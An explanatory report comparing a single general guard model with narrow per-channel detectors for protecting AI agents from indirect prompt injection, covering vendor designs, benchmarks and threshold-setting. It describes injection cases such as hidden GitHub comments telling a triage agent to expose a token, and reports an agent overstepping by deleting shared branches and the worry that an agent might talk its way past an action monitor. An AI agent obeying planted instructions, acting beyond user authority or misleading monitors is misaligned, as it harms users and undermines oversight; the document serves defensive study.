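# One General Guard Model or Many Narrow Detectors for Securing AI Agents

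## What has to be screened and the designs to choose from

An AI agent is a language model with tools, which are functions that let it search a mailbox, fetch a web page, read a file or run a command. Strangers write much of what those tools return, and a few of them include instructions meant to take over the agent. Builders defend against this with guard models, which are separate from the agent and judge whether content or an action is safe to let through. A builder can run one general guard over every kind of content the agent reads, or a set of narrow detectors, each trained or prompted for one kind of content, one kind of threat or one point in the agent's work.

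### How outside text reaches the agent's decisions

An agent works in a loop. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes it with a user who asks how many appointments they have today. The model turns the question into a tool call with the date as its argument, the software runs the call and hands back a result, and the model then either answers or makes another call. Each call depends on everything that came before it:

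next call = model(task, call 1, result 1, …, call t, result t)

An attacker who controls any one of those results can therefore influence the next call. This is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions planted in content the agent reads are meant to make it act against its user's wishes. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described the attack under that name in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacker never types anything to the agent. Gavish (2026) points out in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an assistant with many data sources can also pick up an instruction without any input from its user.

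*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) attributes the weakness to language models having no built-in way to tell where text comes from: the operator's instructions, the user's request and a fetched web page all pass through the same mechanism, and the model can use only their wording to determine what to obey.

How much harm an attack can do depends on the agent's tools. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a command line, which let them edit files, install packages and contact servers. The researchers planted instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models.

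### The four channels

A channel is a route by which outside content reaches the agent. Email is the most open channel because anyone with the address can write to it. Google (2025) named emails, documents and calendar invites as carriers of hidden instructions. The security company Proofpoint has since found criminals selling tools that hide instructions in all three and in web pages, as Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month, according to Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*. Injected email is harder to count than injected web pages because mailboxes are private.

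Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two scanning services, and confirmed about 15,300 injections. Some 70% were in parts of the page that browsers do not display, such as headers, comments and metadata. Many came from site owners who wanted to keep AI systems off their content or find out which visitors were bots, rather than to steal anything. Google's threat researchers ran a similar sweep, and most of their first hits were articles and research papers about prompt injection that only quoted attacks. They still measured a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026.

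Documents can hide text through formatting. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real resumes and found hidden injections in about 1%, typically in tiny type or in a colour that matched the page. Over 90% of these contained no instructions, only lists of skills or invented experience that applicants hoped would raise their score. Zhang and colleagues count this as injection, though it stretches the usual meaning, and a guard that looks for commands will not detect it.

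Coding agents also read text written by strangers. On GitHub, the code-hosting site, any account can file a bug report, and projects now run agents that sort those reports. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found a report to Google's Gemini CLI project that looked ordinary on screen. Its raw text also contained a comment, hidden from the maintainers, that told the project's sorting agent to run a command exposing an access token. Such attacks are rare. Nakibly and Babo confirmed 43 in 142.7 million reports, code submissions and comments, about one in 3.3 million. When they replayed the 43 against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks, and no model carried out any once the hidden comments were removed.

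Hidden text addressed to an AI is much more common on GitHub than attacks. Two thirds of the 2,281 cases that Nakibly and Babo validated were projects leaving notes for their own agents. An outsider who tells a project's agent to skip a security check is attacking it, but the project itself may use nearly identical wording to tell the agent to skip a report. Nakibly and Babo therefore define an attack by its victim, and a detector given only the text has to infer who that is.

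### What happens when a guard flags something

A guard that screens content usually sits between the tool and the agent and checks each tool output, meaning the text or data a tool returns, before the agent reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes this as the easiest defence to deploy because it requires no change to the agent or its model.

The simplest response to a flag is to drop the content. In the set-up in *RAISED* (2026), Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, scores every new tool response, and the software replaces the whole of any flagged response with a notice that the data was omitted. If a mailbox search returns forty emails in one response, one suspicious line makes the agent lose all forty. A builder can instead leave the text in place and attach a warning, which lets the task continue but relies on the agent to discount text it has already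 read. The remaining options are to pause and ask a person, or to stop the task.

The right response depends partly on how sure the guard is. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) treats a guard as a sorter that blocks some items, passes others and defers the rest for review. Harmful items get through without review when the guard is confidently wrong, and the review queue fills up when it is right but unsure.

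### Counting the errors

Suppose an agent reads 500 harmless items and 10 injected ones in a week, and its detector flags 25 of the harmless items and 9 of the injected ones. The detection rate, the share of injected items flagged, is 90%, and the miss rate is 10%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless items flagged, is only 5%. Still, 25 of the 34 flags are false alarms, because harmless items far outnumber injected ones.

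Most detectors produce a score, and the builder picks a threshold above which the detector flags the item. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, give the arithmetic for a guard built from a language model. The model assigns one raw score, z, to the word "safe" and another to "unsafe" as the first word of its answer, and the software converts the pair into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

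The guard flags the item when p(unsafe) reaches the threshold. In the example above, raising the threshold might reduce false alarms from 25 to 5 (a false-positive rate of 1%) but also reduce catches from 9 to 6. A builder therefore learns very little from a detection rate quoted without its false-positive rate.

A threshold's error rate also changes with the content being screened. NeuralTrust set the threshold of its downloadable detector, *prompt-guard-oss-small*, for 1% false positives on its own validation data, and warns that the rate may differ elsewhere. In an example from Liu, a detector named PIGuard gave its top score for injection to a banking tool's message that a password had been updated. A deployment that drops flagged outputs would have failed that user's task with no attacker involved.

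### Three ways of narrowing a detector

Arguments over general and specialised guards often run together three different kinds of specialisation.

A builder can limit a detector to one channel. One of the resume detectors that Zhang and colleagues built looks for type smaller than 4 points, text whose colour nearly matches its background, and regions that leave almost no ink on the rendered page. It then passes only the suspicious excerpts to a language model for a verdict. Converting the PDF to plain text removes all of these signals. For web pages, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) lists WebSentinel, which specialises in page structure, and SnapGuard, which works from screenshots.

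Detectors can also be narrowed by threat, such as injection, leaks of personal data, or harmful content like instructions for violence. Wang and Li use one language model to screen for harmful content and manipulation, and a separate, lighter pipeline to find and mask personal data. Both can run on an email or a web page.

The last way to divide the screening is by position, separating what the agent reads from what it does. An action check judges what the agent is about to do. *ActGuard* (2026) audits actions before the agent executes them, so it doesn't need to discard whole tool outputs. ClawGuard, another system that *Beyond Pattern Matching* lists, blocks tool calls whose arguments break that session's rules. One action check can serve every channel, since a request to forward a file looks much the same whether an email or a web page prompted it.

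One detector can be narrow in one respect and general in another. Prompt Guard 2, as *RAISED* uses it, detects a narrow range of threats at one position but takes text from any channel. A study that splits guards by threat therefore gives only indirect evidence on whether email and code need separate detectors. The word "channel" also varies in meaning. Sheltron's Prompt Guard 68M, a small open detector, has an output labelled "channel", but its values are direct, indirect and mixed, which describe how an injection arrives and don't specify whether it came by email or web.

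### The range of designs

Between the two pure designs lie several compromises, and deployed products often mix them.

At one end, a single model screens everything and receives only the text. It has to recognize the same danger in many forms. Pham and colleagues trained a small guard to do this. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as user prompts, model responses, conversations, records of an agent's actions and records of several agents working together, then rewarded the model for treating the versions of a case alike.

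A detector can also be told where its input came from. Sheltron's detector accepts markers for a text's role, trust level and source type. Liu tested the effect of a marker by labeling the same outputs as tool results instead of as "other". False positives fell from 28.6% to 10.6% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, and from 85.6% to 4.4% on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, however, detection fell from 30.3% to 20.1% on AgentDojo and rose from 92.3% to 95.2% on τ-bench. The marker covered tool results in general, so a more specific one, such as email or code, could have a different effect.

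One base model can also do several jobs, through different prompts or different output heads (final parts of the network that each produce a separate result). OpenGuardrails accepts a list of forbidden categories and a threshold with each request, so a builder could treat email more strictly than code without further training. Sheltron's detector returns 22 numbers from one reading, covering whether an attack is present, how it arrives, what it targets and which techniques it uses. Prompts are easier to change than heads, but a prompt may limit which attacks the model catches. Liu asked a general-purpose model whether a text tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. It caught 69% and 61% of two groups of code attacks, but only 1% of attacks that altered how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu tried only one wording, so we don't know how much of that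 gap is due to the prompt.

Further along, a router decides which of several expert models examine an item. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, built a system with five experts split by threat: agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The router, itself a language model, reads the conversation and selects which experts to call, and the system reports every violation that any of them finds. If the router selects no experts, the item passes as safe without any expert examining it.

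The design at the far end of the range uses fully separate detectors, each with its own training data, threshold and upkeep. The router can then be a fixed rule that sends whatever the mail tool returns to the email detector. The detectors can also work differently from one another, so one might render PDFs and measure ink while another strips hidden comments out of bug reports. Pham and colleagues are unenthusiastic about the result and describe practitioners stitching together "a zoo of guardrails".

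### An invented office assistant

The figures below are invented to make the choice concrete. An office assistant receives 1,000 injected items a year, half of them from the web. Its builder can install a general guard that misses 20% of injected items on every channel, or four narrow detectors that miss 5% on the web, 10% in email, 15% in documents and 40% in code.

| Channel | Injected items a year | Missed by the general guard | Missed by the narrow detector |
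|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 500 | 100 | 25 |
| Email | 300 | 60 | 30 |
| Documents | 100 | 20 | 15 |
| Code | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 110 |

The narrow detectors let through 90 fewer items than the general model over the year, but twice as many in code. These totals assume attackers keep to the same mix of channels all year and every item reaches the right detector. They also leave out false alarms and count an injection that alters a summary the same as one that steals a password.

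## How AI companies divide the screening in deployed agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads project files, web pages, terminal output and replies from outside services. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, one guard checks everything the agent reads, with no separate detector for each source, and another checks what the agent is about to do.

### Claude Code's two guards

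By default, Claude Code asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worries that people stop reading them closely. Auto mode uses models to make these decisions.

A probe scans tool outputs for signs of prompt injection before the agent reads them. If text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the software adds a warning but still passes the text along. The probe is general across channels, since it scans web pages and source files the same way, but it checks for only one threat.

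The agent then chooses an action. File reads and searches go ahead without further checks because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, and the user can review them later through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web fetches and changes to files elsewhere on the machine, goes to an action check. Auto mode also suspends any blanket permissions the user has granted, such as permission to run any shell command, because those permissions would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

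The action check is a language model working in two stages. It first answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it blocks, it examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| | Ordinary tool calls wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
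|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40, but it lets more dangerous actions through. The overeager actions came from real sessions in which the agent, trying to help, did more than its user had authorised. In one incident, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches and it began deleting them from the shared server. The 17% miss rate is about nine actions out of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

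These figures provide little evidence about injection, because Anthropic built none of the three sets from injected content and gives no error rates for the probe. The synthetic leaks come closest, since many injections try to make an agent send secrets to an outside server.

Claude Code can also delegate part of a task to a second agent, which takes its instructions from the first agent instead of the user. To the second agent, a task the user never wanted would look fully authorised, so the action check also runs when the first agent delegates. It runs again when the second agent reports back, in case something that agent read has taken control of it.

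### What an action check should be allowed to read

Anthropic gives its action check only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, removing all tool outputs and the agent's own prose. Hostile text enters through tool outputs, so a model that never reads them is hard to attack directly. The agent's prose is a risk because the agent might use it to argue persuasively for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user approved it earlier.

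The action check can often work without the text withheld from it. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's `.env` file, which typically holds passwords and keys, to some web address. The check never sees that instruction, but sending keys to a stranger is wrong whatever prompted it. Other actions are harder to judge without the text. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the check can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

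Anthropic also tested the check with other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made it worse at catching overeager actions. Supplying only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the check then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Google made a similar choice for the agent in its Chrome browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a planning model that reads web pages and proposes clicks and keystrokes. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects each one. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, not unfiltered web content. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes the critic the same way eight months later.

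Meta's open-source toolkit LlamaFirewall, by contrast, lets a guard read the agent's reasoning. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) built it from three parts. Prompt Guard 2 scans incoming text for injection. AlignmentCheck, a prompted language model, reads the agent's reasoning for signs that the agent has drifted from the user's goal. CodeShield searches the code the agent writes for insecure patterns. It does not examine code that strangers wrote, so it is not a detector for the code channel.

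On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time with no guard. Prompt Guard 2 alone reduced that to 7.5%, AlignmentCheck alone to 2.9%, and the two together to 1.75%. With both running, the agent completed 42.7% of its tasks, down from 47.7% with no guard, and AlignmentCheck accounted for most of the loss.

So an auditor that reads the agent's reasoning can catch many attacks. But AgentDojo predates LlamaFirewall, and its attacks weren't written to make an agent persuade an auditor, which is the case that worries Anthropic. The two companies also tested on different data, so their figures can't settle which is right.

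### Detectors for what the agent reads

In browser agents, the channels partly merge. OpenAI (2025) equipped Operator, an agent that used websites by viewing the screen, with a monitor that examined the current screenshot, so emails, PDFs and bug reports all reached the monitor as images of a browser window. OpenAI called the monitor the primary layer of defence against injection. In tests of the model's own resistance, it was still susceptible in 20% of cases.

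Chrome's injection classifier also checks every page the agent views. It runs in parallel with the planning model, so the planner may have already processed a hostile page by the time the classifier flags it, but Chrome can still stop the resulting action.

Both companies require more human oversight on some sites. Operator required its user to watch while it worked on high-risk sites such as email. Chrome uses a fixed list to identify banking and medical sites, and asks the user to confirm before the agent opens one. A builder who considers email riskier than the open web can require similar oversight for email without training an email detector.

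OpenAI's later agents take in more than screenshots. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists a visual browser, a terminal and direct connections to services such as Google Drive. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which covers OpenAI's own browser, lists emails, attachments, calendar invites, shared documents and web pages as possible carriers of injected prompts. It describes training the agent against attacks that an automated attacker finds. It also mentions monitoring, but OpenAI does not disclose whether the monitoring differs by channel.

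OpenAI has also argued against relying on input detectors of any kind. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looks like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, but contains instructions for the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time with one particular user request. OpenAI compares recognising such a message to recognising a lie, often without the necessary context, and reports that guards placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch attacks this well developed. A detector built for email might be better at recognising typical office mail, but it couldn't determine whether the restructuring was real.

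OpenAI added a check called Safe Url, which looks for cases where an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It covers page visits in Atlas, and both searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's research tool. Safe Url targets only this threat, and OpenAI cautions that the link safeguards don't establish that a page's content is trustworthy.

Google is less clear about how it divides screening for Gemini in Workspace, the assistant built into Gmail and Docs. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes machine-learning models that detect malicious instructions "within various formats, such as emails and files", but doesn't specify whether email and files have separate models or each model reads both. Gavish lists fixed rules, trained classifiers and prompted language models among the defences,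 and doesn't divide them by channel either. Google simulates attacks on Gmail and Docs with each defence switched on and off to measure its effect. A builder can run the same kind of test on a single general guard, since finding out that it is weak on email doesn't require a separate email detector.

Google also divides by threat. A separate check, based on the company's Safe Browsing service, removes suspicious links from Gemini's answers.

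### Microsoft's general guards and its email detector

Microsoft runs general and narrow detectors side by side. Its general guard is Prompt Shields, a classifier that developers can call from their own applications. According to Microsoft, it filters instructions embedded in documents, web pages or emails (Microsoft, 2025) and was trained on known injection techniques in several languages (Microsoft, 2025). Prompt Shields only detects attacks, so the developer's application has to handle the response.

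For agents that run on an employee's computer, Microsoft offers a preview feature in Defender for Endpoint, its security product for individual machines. The feature scans content from any source for injection when the user submits a prompt, before a tool runs, and after the tool returns its result. It works with Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent, so a company could run Microsoft's checks on top of Anthropic's.

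Microsoft discloses less about Microsoft 365 Copilot. It says that classifiers detect and block prompt injection "at multiple layers" of the assistant, and that a person must start or approve privileged actions such as sending an email. It doesn't disclose whether it uses different classifiers for mail, documents and web pages.

The company's other recent detector covers only incoming email. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced injection protection for Defender for Office 365, its mail-filtering service for companies. The detector looks for messages meant to make an assistant leak data, list its tools or reveal its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). Microsoft switched it on by default for customers with the higher-tier licence. It planned general release for early September, but revised the timetable on September 2 (Microsoft, 2026).

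Email was a practical place to add the new detector because the mail filter already examined each message for spam and fraud, and customers already had a quarantine, a way to report false alarms and a list for exceptions. The detector also acts before a message reaches a mailbox, where Microsoft's search index could pick up hidden text and supply it to Copilot (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections*, 2026).

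The licence leaves a gap, however. Copilot can read shared mailboxes, such as one for customer enquiries, if its user has access to them. These mailboxes receive mail from strangers, and Office 365 for IT Pros concludes that companies should license them for the new protection too. Microsoft also offers a rule that stops Copilot from using external email in its answers, whatever the message contains. The rule does not require the higher-tier licence and covers mail that arrived before the company adopted it, but it also excludes harmless mail.

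### Singapore's central guard

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, uses an almost purely general design, in which one central service screens prompts for public-service chatbots. The service checks what people type to chatbots, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that read strangers' emails and files.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes how a small general-purpose model screens for prompt attacks. The model first identifies what the person wants, setting aside any framing, such as a claim that the request is for a novel. It then categorizes the request, rates the possible harm and must challenge its own draft verdict. It gives its final verdict with high, medium or low confidence, and the software converts this into a score from 0 (confidently safe) to 1 (confidently an attack).

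The researchers tested it on 770 harmless prompts from real chatbot traffic and 159 attacks that a model had generated and refined. The harmless set deliberately included blunt commands that resemble attacks. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model in service, caught 138 of the attacks and took about 1.5 seconds per prompt. Its published precision implies about 30 false alarms, or roughly 4% of the harmless prompts.

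Le and colleagues then asked whether several models would do better than one. They ran up to four judges in parallel and combined the scores:

pooled score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is a judge's score, w is that judge's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The pool flags a prompt when the weighted total exceeds a threshold, so it can miss an attack that one judge detects. For example, two judges might have weights of 0.4 and 0.6, with a threshold of 0.8. If the first gives an attack a score of 1.0 (certain attack) and the second gives it 0.4 (leaning towards safe), the total is 0.64 and the attack gets through.

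The researchers compared pools by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards a detector both for catching attacks and for being right when it flags something:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The best single judge had a precision, the share of flags that are correct, of 0.880, and the best pool, with three models, had 0.901. Most pools did worse than a smaller group of their own members. Only four of the ten pairs beat their better judge, two of ten trios beat their best pair, and none of the five groups of four beat its best trio. A pool is also only as fast as its slowest member. Le and colleagues suggest using their preferred pair to label data offline, not for live screening.

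This result is a reason not to assume that adding more judges will help. It doesn't count against specialised detectors, because all the judges read the same prompts and had the same job. An email detector and a code detector would examine different material, so nobody would need to average their scores.

### What each guard does with a flag

| Guard | What it examines | Response to a flag |
|---|---|---|
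| Claude Code, probe | Tool outputs | Adds a warning |
| Claude Code, action check | User messages and tool calls | Refuses the action and gives the agent the reason |
| Chrome, page classifier | Every page the agent views | Prevents actions based on the flagged content |
| Chrome, critic | Metadata about the proposed action | Vetoes the action and sends the planner feedback |
| Gemini in Workspace | Emails and files | Leaves out the flagged items, or blocks the request if all are suspicious |
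| Defender for Office 365 | Incoming email | Quarantines the message as phishing |
| Defender for Endpoint | Prompts, tool calls and tool responses | Blocks or only records, as the company chooses |
| Operator, monitor | Current screenshot | Pauses the agent |
| ChatGPT, Safe Url | Data about to leave the conversation | Asks the user, or blocks and has the agent try another way |

Google says Gemini leaves a suspicious email out of its summary and tells the user that it excluded some content, so a mailbox search doesn't lose forty emails because of one suspicious line. This requires software that treats each email as a separate item, which a guard can't do if it receives the whole search result as one block of text.

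The harm from a false alarm depends on whether the agent can carry on. If each call in a Claude Code session had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, a session of 200 calls would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. Ending the session at every block would make long tasks impractical, so the agent gets the reason for the block and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks the user to step in, or ends the process if no user is present. Microsoft suggests that companies start Defender for Endpoint in its recording mode and turn on blocking only after checking how accurate the flags are.

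### Division by position, threat and channel

Companies most often divide screening by the stage at which it happens. Claude Code and Chrome each have one guard for content and another for actions, LlamaFirewall separates incoming text from reasoning and generated code, and Defender for Endpoint scans before and after each tool call. In Claude Code and Chrome, the action guard also uses different evidence from the content guard. It can work from the user's request and the proposed action, whereas separate detectors for email and web pages would both have to read text an attacker wrote.

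The next division is by threat, with separate checks for suspicious links, leaked data and insecure code. Among these companies, only Microsoft has clearly described an injection detector for a single channel, which it built into an existing mail filter. Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, trained a detector called BrowseSafe for web pages.

A company that doesn't mention channels may still use different detectors for different channels, and Google's wording in particular fits either design. None of these companies has published a test comparing channel detectors with a general guard in its own product. Their choices may depend as much on cost and existing infrastructure as on how many attacks each design catches.

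## Measuring detectors on the agent's own inputs and setting thresholds

A builder can run the comparison that these companies have not published, using the agent's own tools, some harmless tasks and a collection of known attacks. Liu developed a procedure for this and applied it to fifteen detectors released between 2023 and 2026, and to two general-purpose language models acting as judges. A detector's score on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its score on another, which casts doubt on any product's claim to be general.

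### Replaying the agent's tool calls

The procedure starts with harmless tasks. *AgentDojo* (2024) provides 97 tasks, 629 security cases and the tool calls that solve each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and saved every output in the form an agent would receive it. All 339 outputs were harmless because nobody had planted attacks in the simulated mailboxes and bank accounts. The same replay on τ-bench's 675 retail and airline tasks produced another 1,533 outputs. A builder could do this with a test account and the tool calls from ordinary sessions.

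The next step is to repeat the replay with attacks planted wherever a stranger could write. An output counts as injected if it differs from what the same call returned in the clean run. Liu also tried the simpler method of searching outputs for the attack's wording, but it failed because AgentDojo converts its outputs to YAML, a structured text format, which re-wraps long lines. The search labelled every output carrying one of the attacks as harmless, so a detector that correctly flagged them would have appeared to raise false alarms. τ-bench has no built-in places for attacks, so Liu inserted instructions from InjecAgent, a separate collection of 62 attacks, into product names, which sellers write on a real marketplace.

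The tester then adjusts each detector's threshold until it flags 1% of the harmless outputs, and compares detection rates at those thresholds. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) wanted a stricter standard because harmless traffic far outnumbers attacks. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their detector caught 65.3% of the injections in their benchmark, while Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 9.4%.

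The tester also counts blocked tasks, or tasks in which the detector flags at least one harmless output. Finally, the tester checks what the developers trained the detector on, because a benchmark score means much less if the training data included the same benchmark or text from the same generator.

### What the detectors caught

Liu's third benchmark, BIPIA, plants attack strings in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. In the table below, the two columns for harmless AgentDojo content use each detector's default threshold. The detection columns use the threshold that gave 1% false positives on that benchmark.

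| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% | 3.1% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
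| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| TestSavant-L | 3.2% | 10.3% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1% | 7.2% | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1% | 34.0% | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
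| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard ranks first on BIPIA and thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Liu measured how well the rankings agree with Kendall's rank correlation:

correlation = (pairs of detectors in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

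The rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they agree on half the pairs, as two random rankings would on average. For detection, it was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. With only fifteen detectors, chance could explain all three values.

False-positive rates were more consistent. Their correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67, so about five out of six pairs of detectors ranked in the same order on both. A builder who sees a detector over-flag one set of tool outputs can therefore expect it to over-flag another. But a detector's false-positive rate on ordinary prose doesn't predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's.

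Much of this over-flagging comes from formatting. On AgentDojo's test set with planted attacks, removing the YAML field names cut PIGuard's false positives from 20.0% to 6.7% and barely changed its detection at the default threshold. PIGuard still wasn't useful on AgentDojo, because it caught only 3.0% of injections when Liu fixed false positives at 1%.

Detection rates also varied with the attacker's goal. Some BIPIA attacks ask for an unrelated, harmless task instead of the user's own. PIGuard caught 93% of these and Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, but no other detector caught more than 20%. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that changed the answer to the user's question, but only 16% of one group of code attacks. The attacks in these benchmarks are fixed, and an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would probably lower its detection rate further.

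### What the developers trained them on

Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in the training data that PIGuard's developers published. They were whole emails, tables and code answers, with and without attacks. BIPIA divides its attack strings into a training half and a test half, and the developers used only the training half. The 95.1% detection rate was measured on the test half, so PIGuard had not memorised those attacks. But the same generator produced both halves, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of content.

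PIGuard's training data includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts, not as text inside a tool output. When Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of outputs with an unfamiliar one, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the text around it was new.

Horizon-Labs' training sources, by contrast, include five public collections of injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched them for exact copies of the three benchmarks' attacks and found none, yet Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training inputs in form. The evidence is good but narrow, since only these two developers published enough to check. The search also couldn't find paraphrased attacks.

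*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a similar result for probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The study used 18 datasets and measured AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless item. AUC was 0.996 when training and test items came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the probe was trained on 17 datasets and tested on the one left out. One dataset consisted of harmless office emails from the Enron collection. The probe flagged 0.8% of these emails when its training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it included none.

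The choice of harmless test items can mislead as much as the choice of attacks. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* praised PIGuard for catching 96% of BIPIA's email attacks and 94% of its table attacks. The harmless items in that test were prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, instead of clean emails and tables. The published precision implies that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of those prompts. Liu found that it flagged only 0.2% of BIPIA's own clean content.

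A general detector can accept text from anywhere and still recognise attacks in only a few kinds of text. None of the fifteen caught more than half the injections on all three benchmarks. Horizon-Labs came closest, and its lowest detection rate was 37.7%, on BIPIA. PIGuard is in practice a narrow detector for BIPIA-like emails, tables and code answers. A builder considering a general guard should therefore ask the vendor for its detection rate on each channel, at a stated false-positive rate, and should run the replay if the vendor can't supply this. These results don't establish that a separate detector for each channel would do better, because the three benchmarks differ in their attacks and formats as well as their sources.

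### Choosing a threshold in advance

Liu picked each 1% threshold using the same harmless outputs that served for the test, which flatters the detectors. A deployed guard needs its threshold beforehand. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested a method for doing this on email. Their detectors looked for phishing and spam, not injection, but the method works with any detector that gives a score. The builder collects n harmless emails that played no part in training, scores them, and then calculates for each new email:

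p = (1 + number of those n emails scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

The guard flags the email if p is at or below the target rate. With 1,000 harmless emails and a target of 1%, it flags a new email only if at most nine of the thousand score at least as high. As long as new harmless mail comes from the same mix as the collected mail, the false-positive rate will on average be no higher than the target. The method doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate.

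*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a guarantee that holds on average from one that holds with high probability for the particular sample a builder collected. The second, stronger guarantee requires a stricter threshold and usually more data.

With n harmless items, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% target needs at least 99 items. With five items, the lowest achievable target is 16.7%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets separate thresholds for different kinds of field in a tool call, but it had too few credential fields for this and had to pool them with other high-risk fields. In practice, even 99 items are too few. When Bista and colleagues used 100 emails, their best detector's false-positive rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points across samples. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points, and they recommend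 using at least that many.

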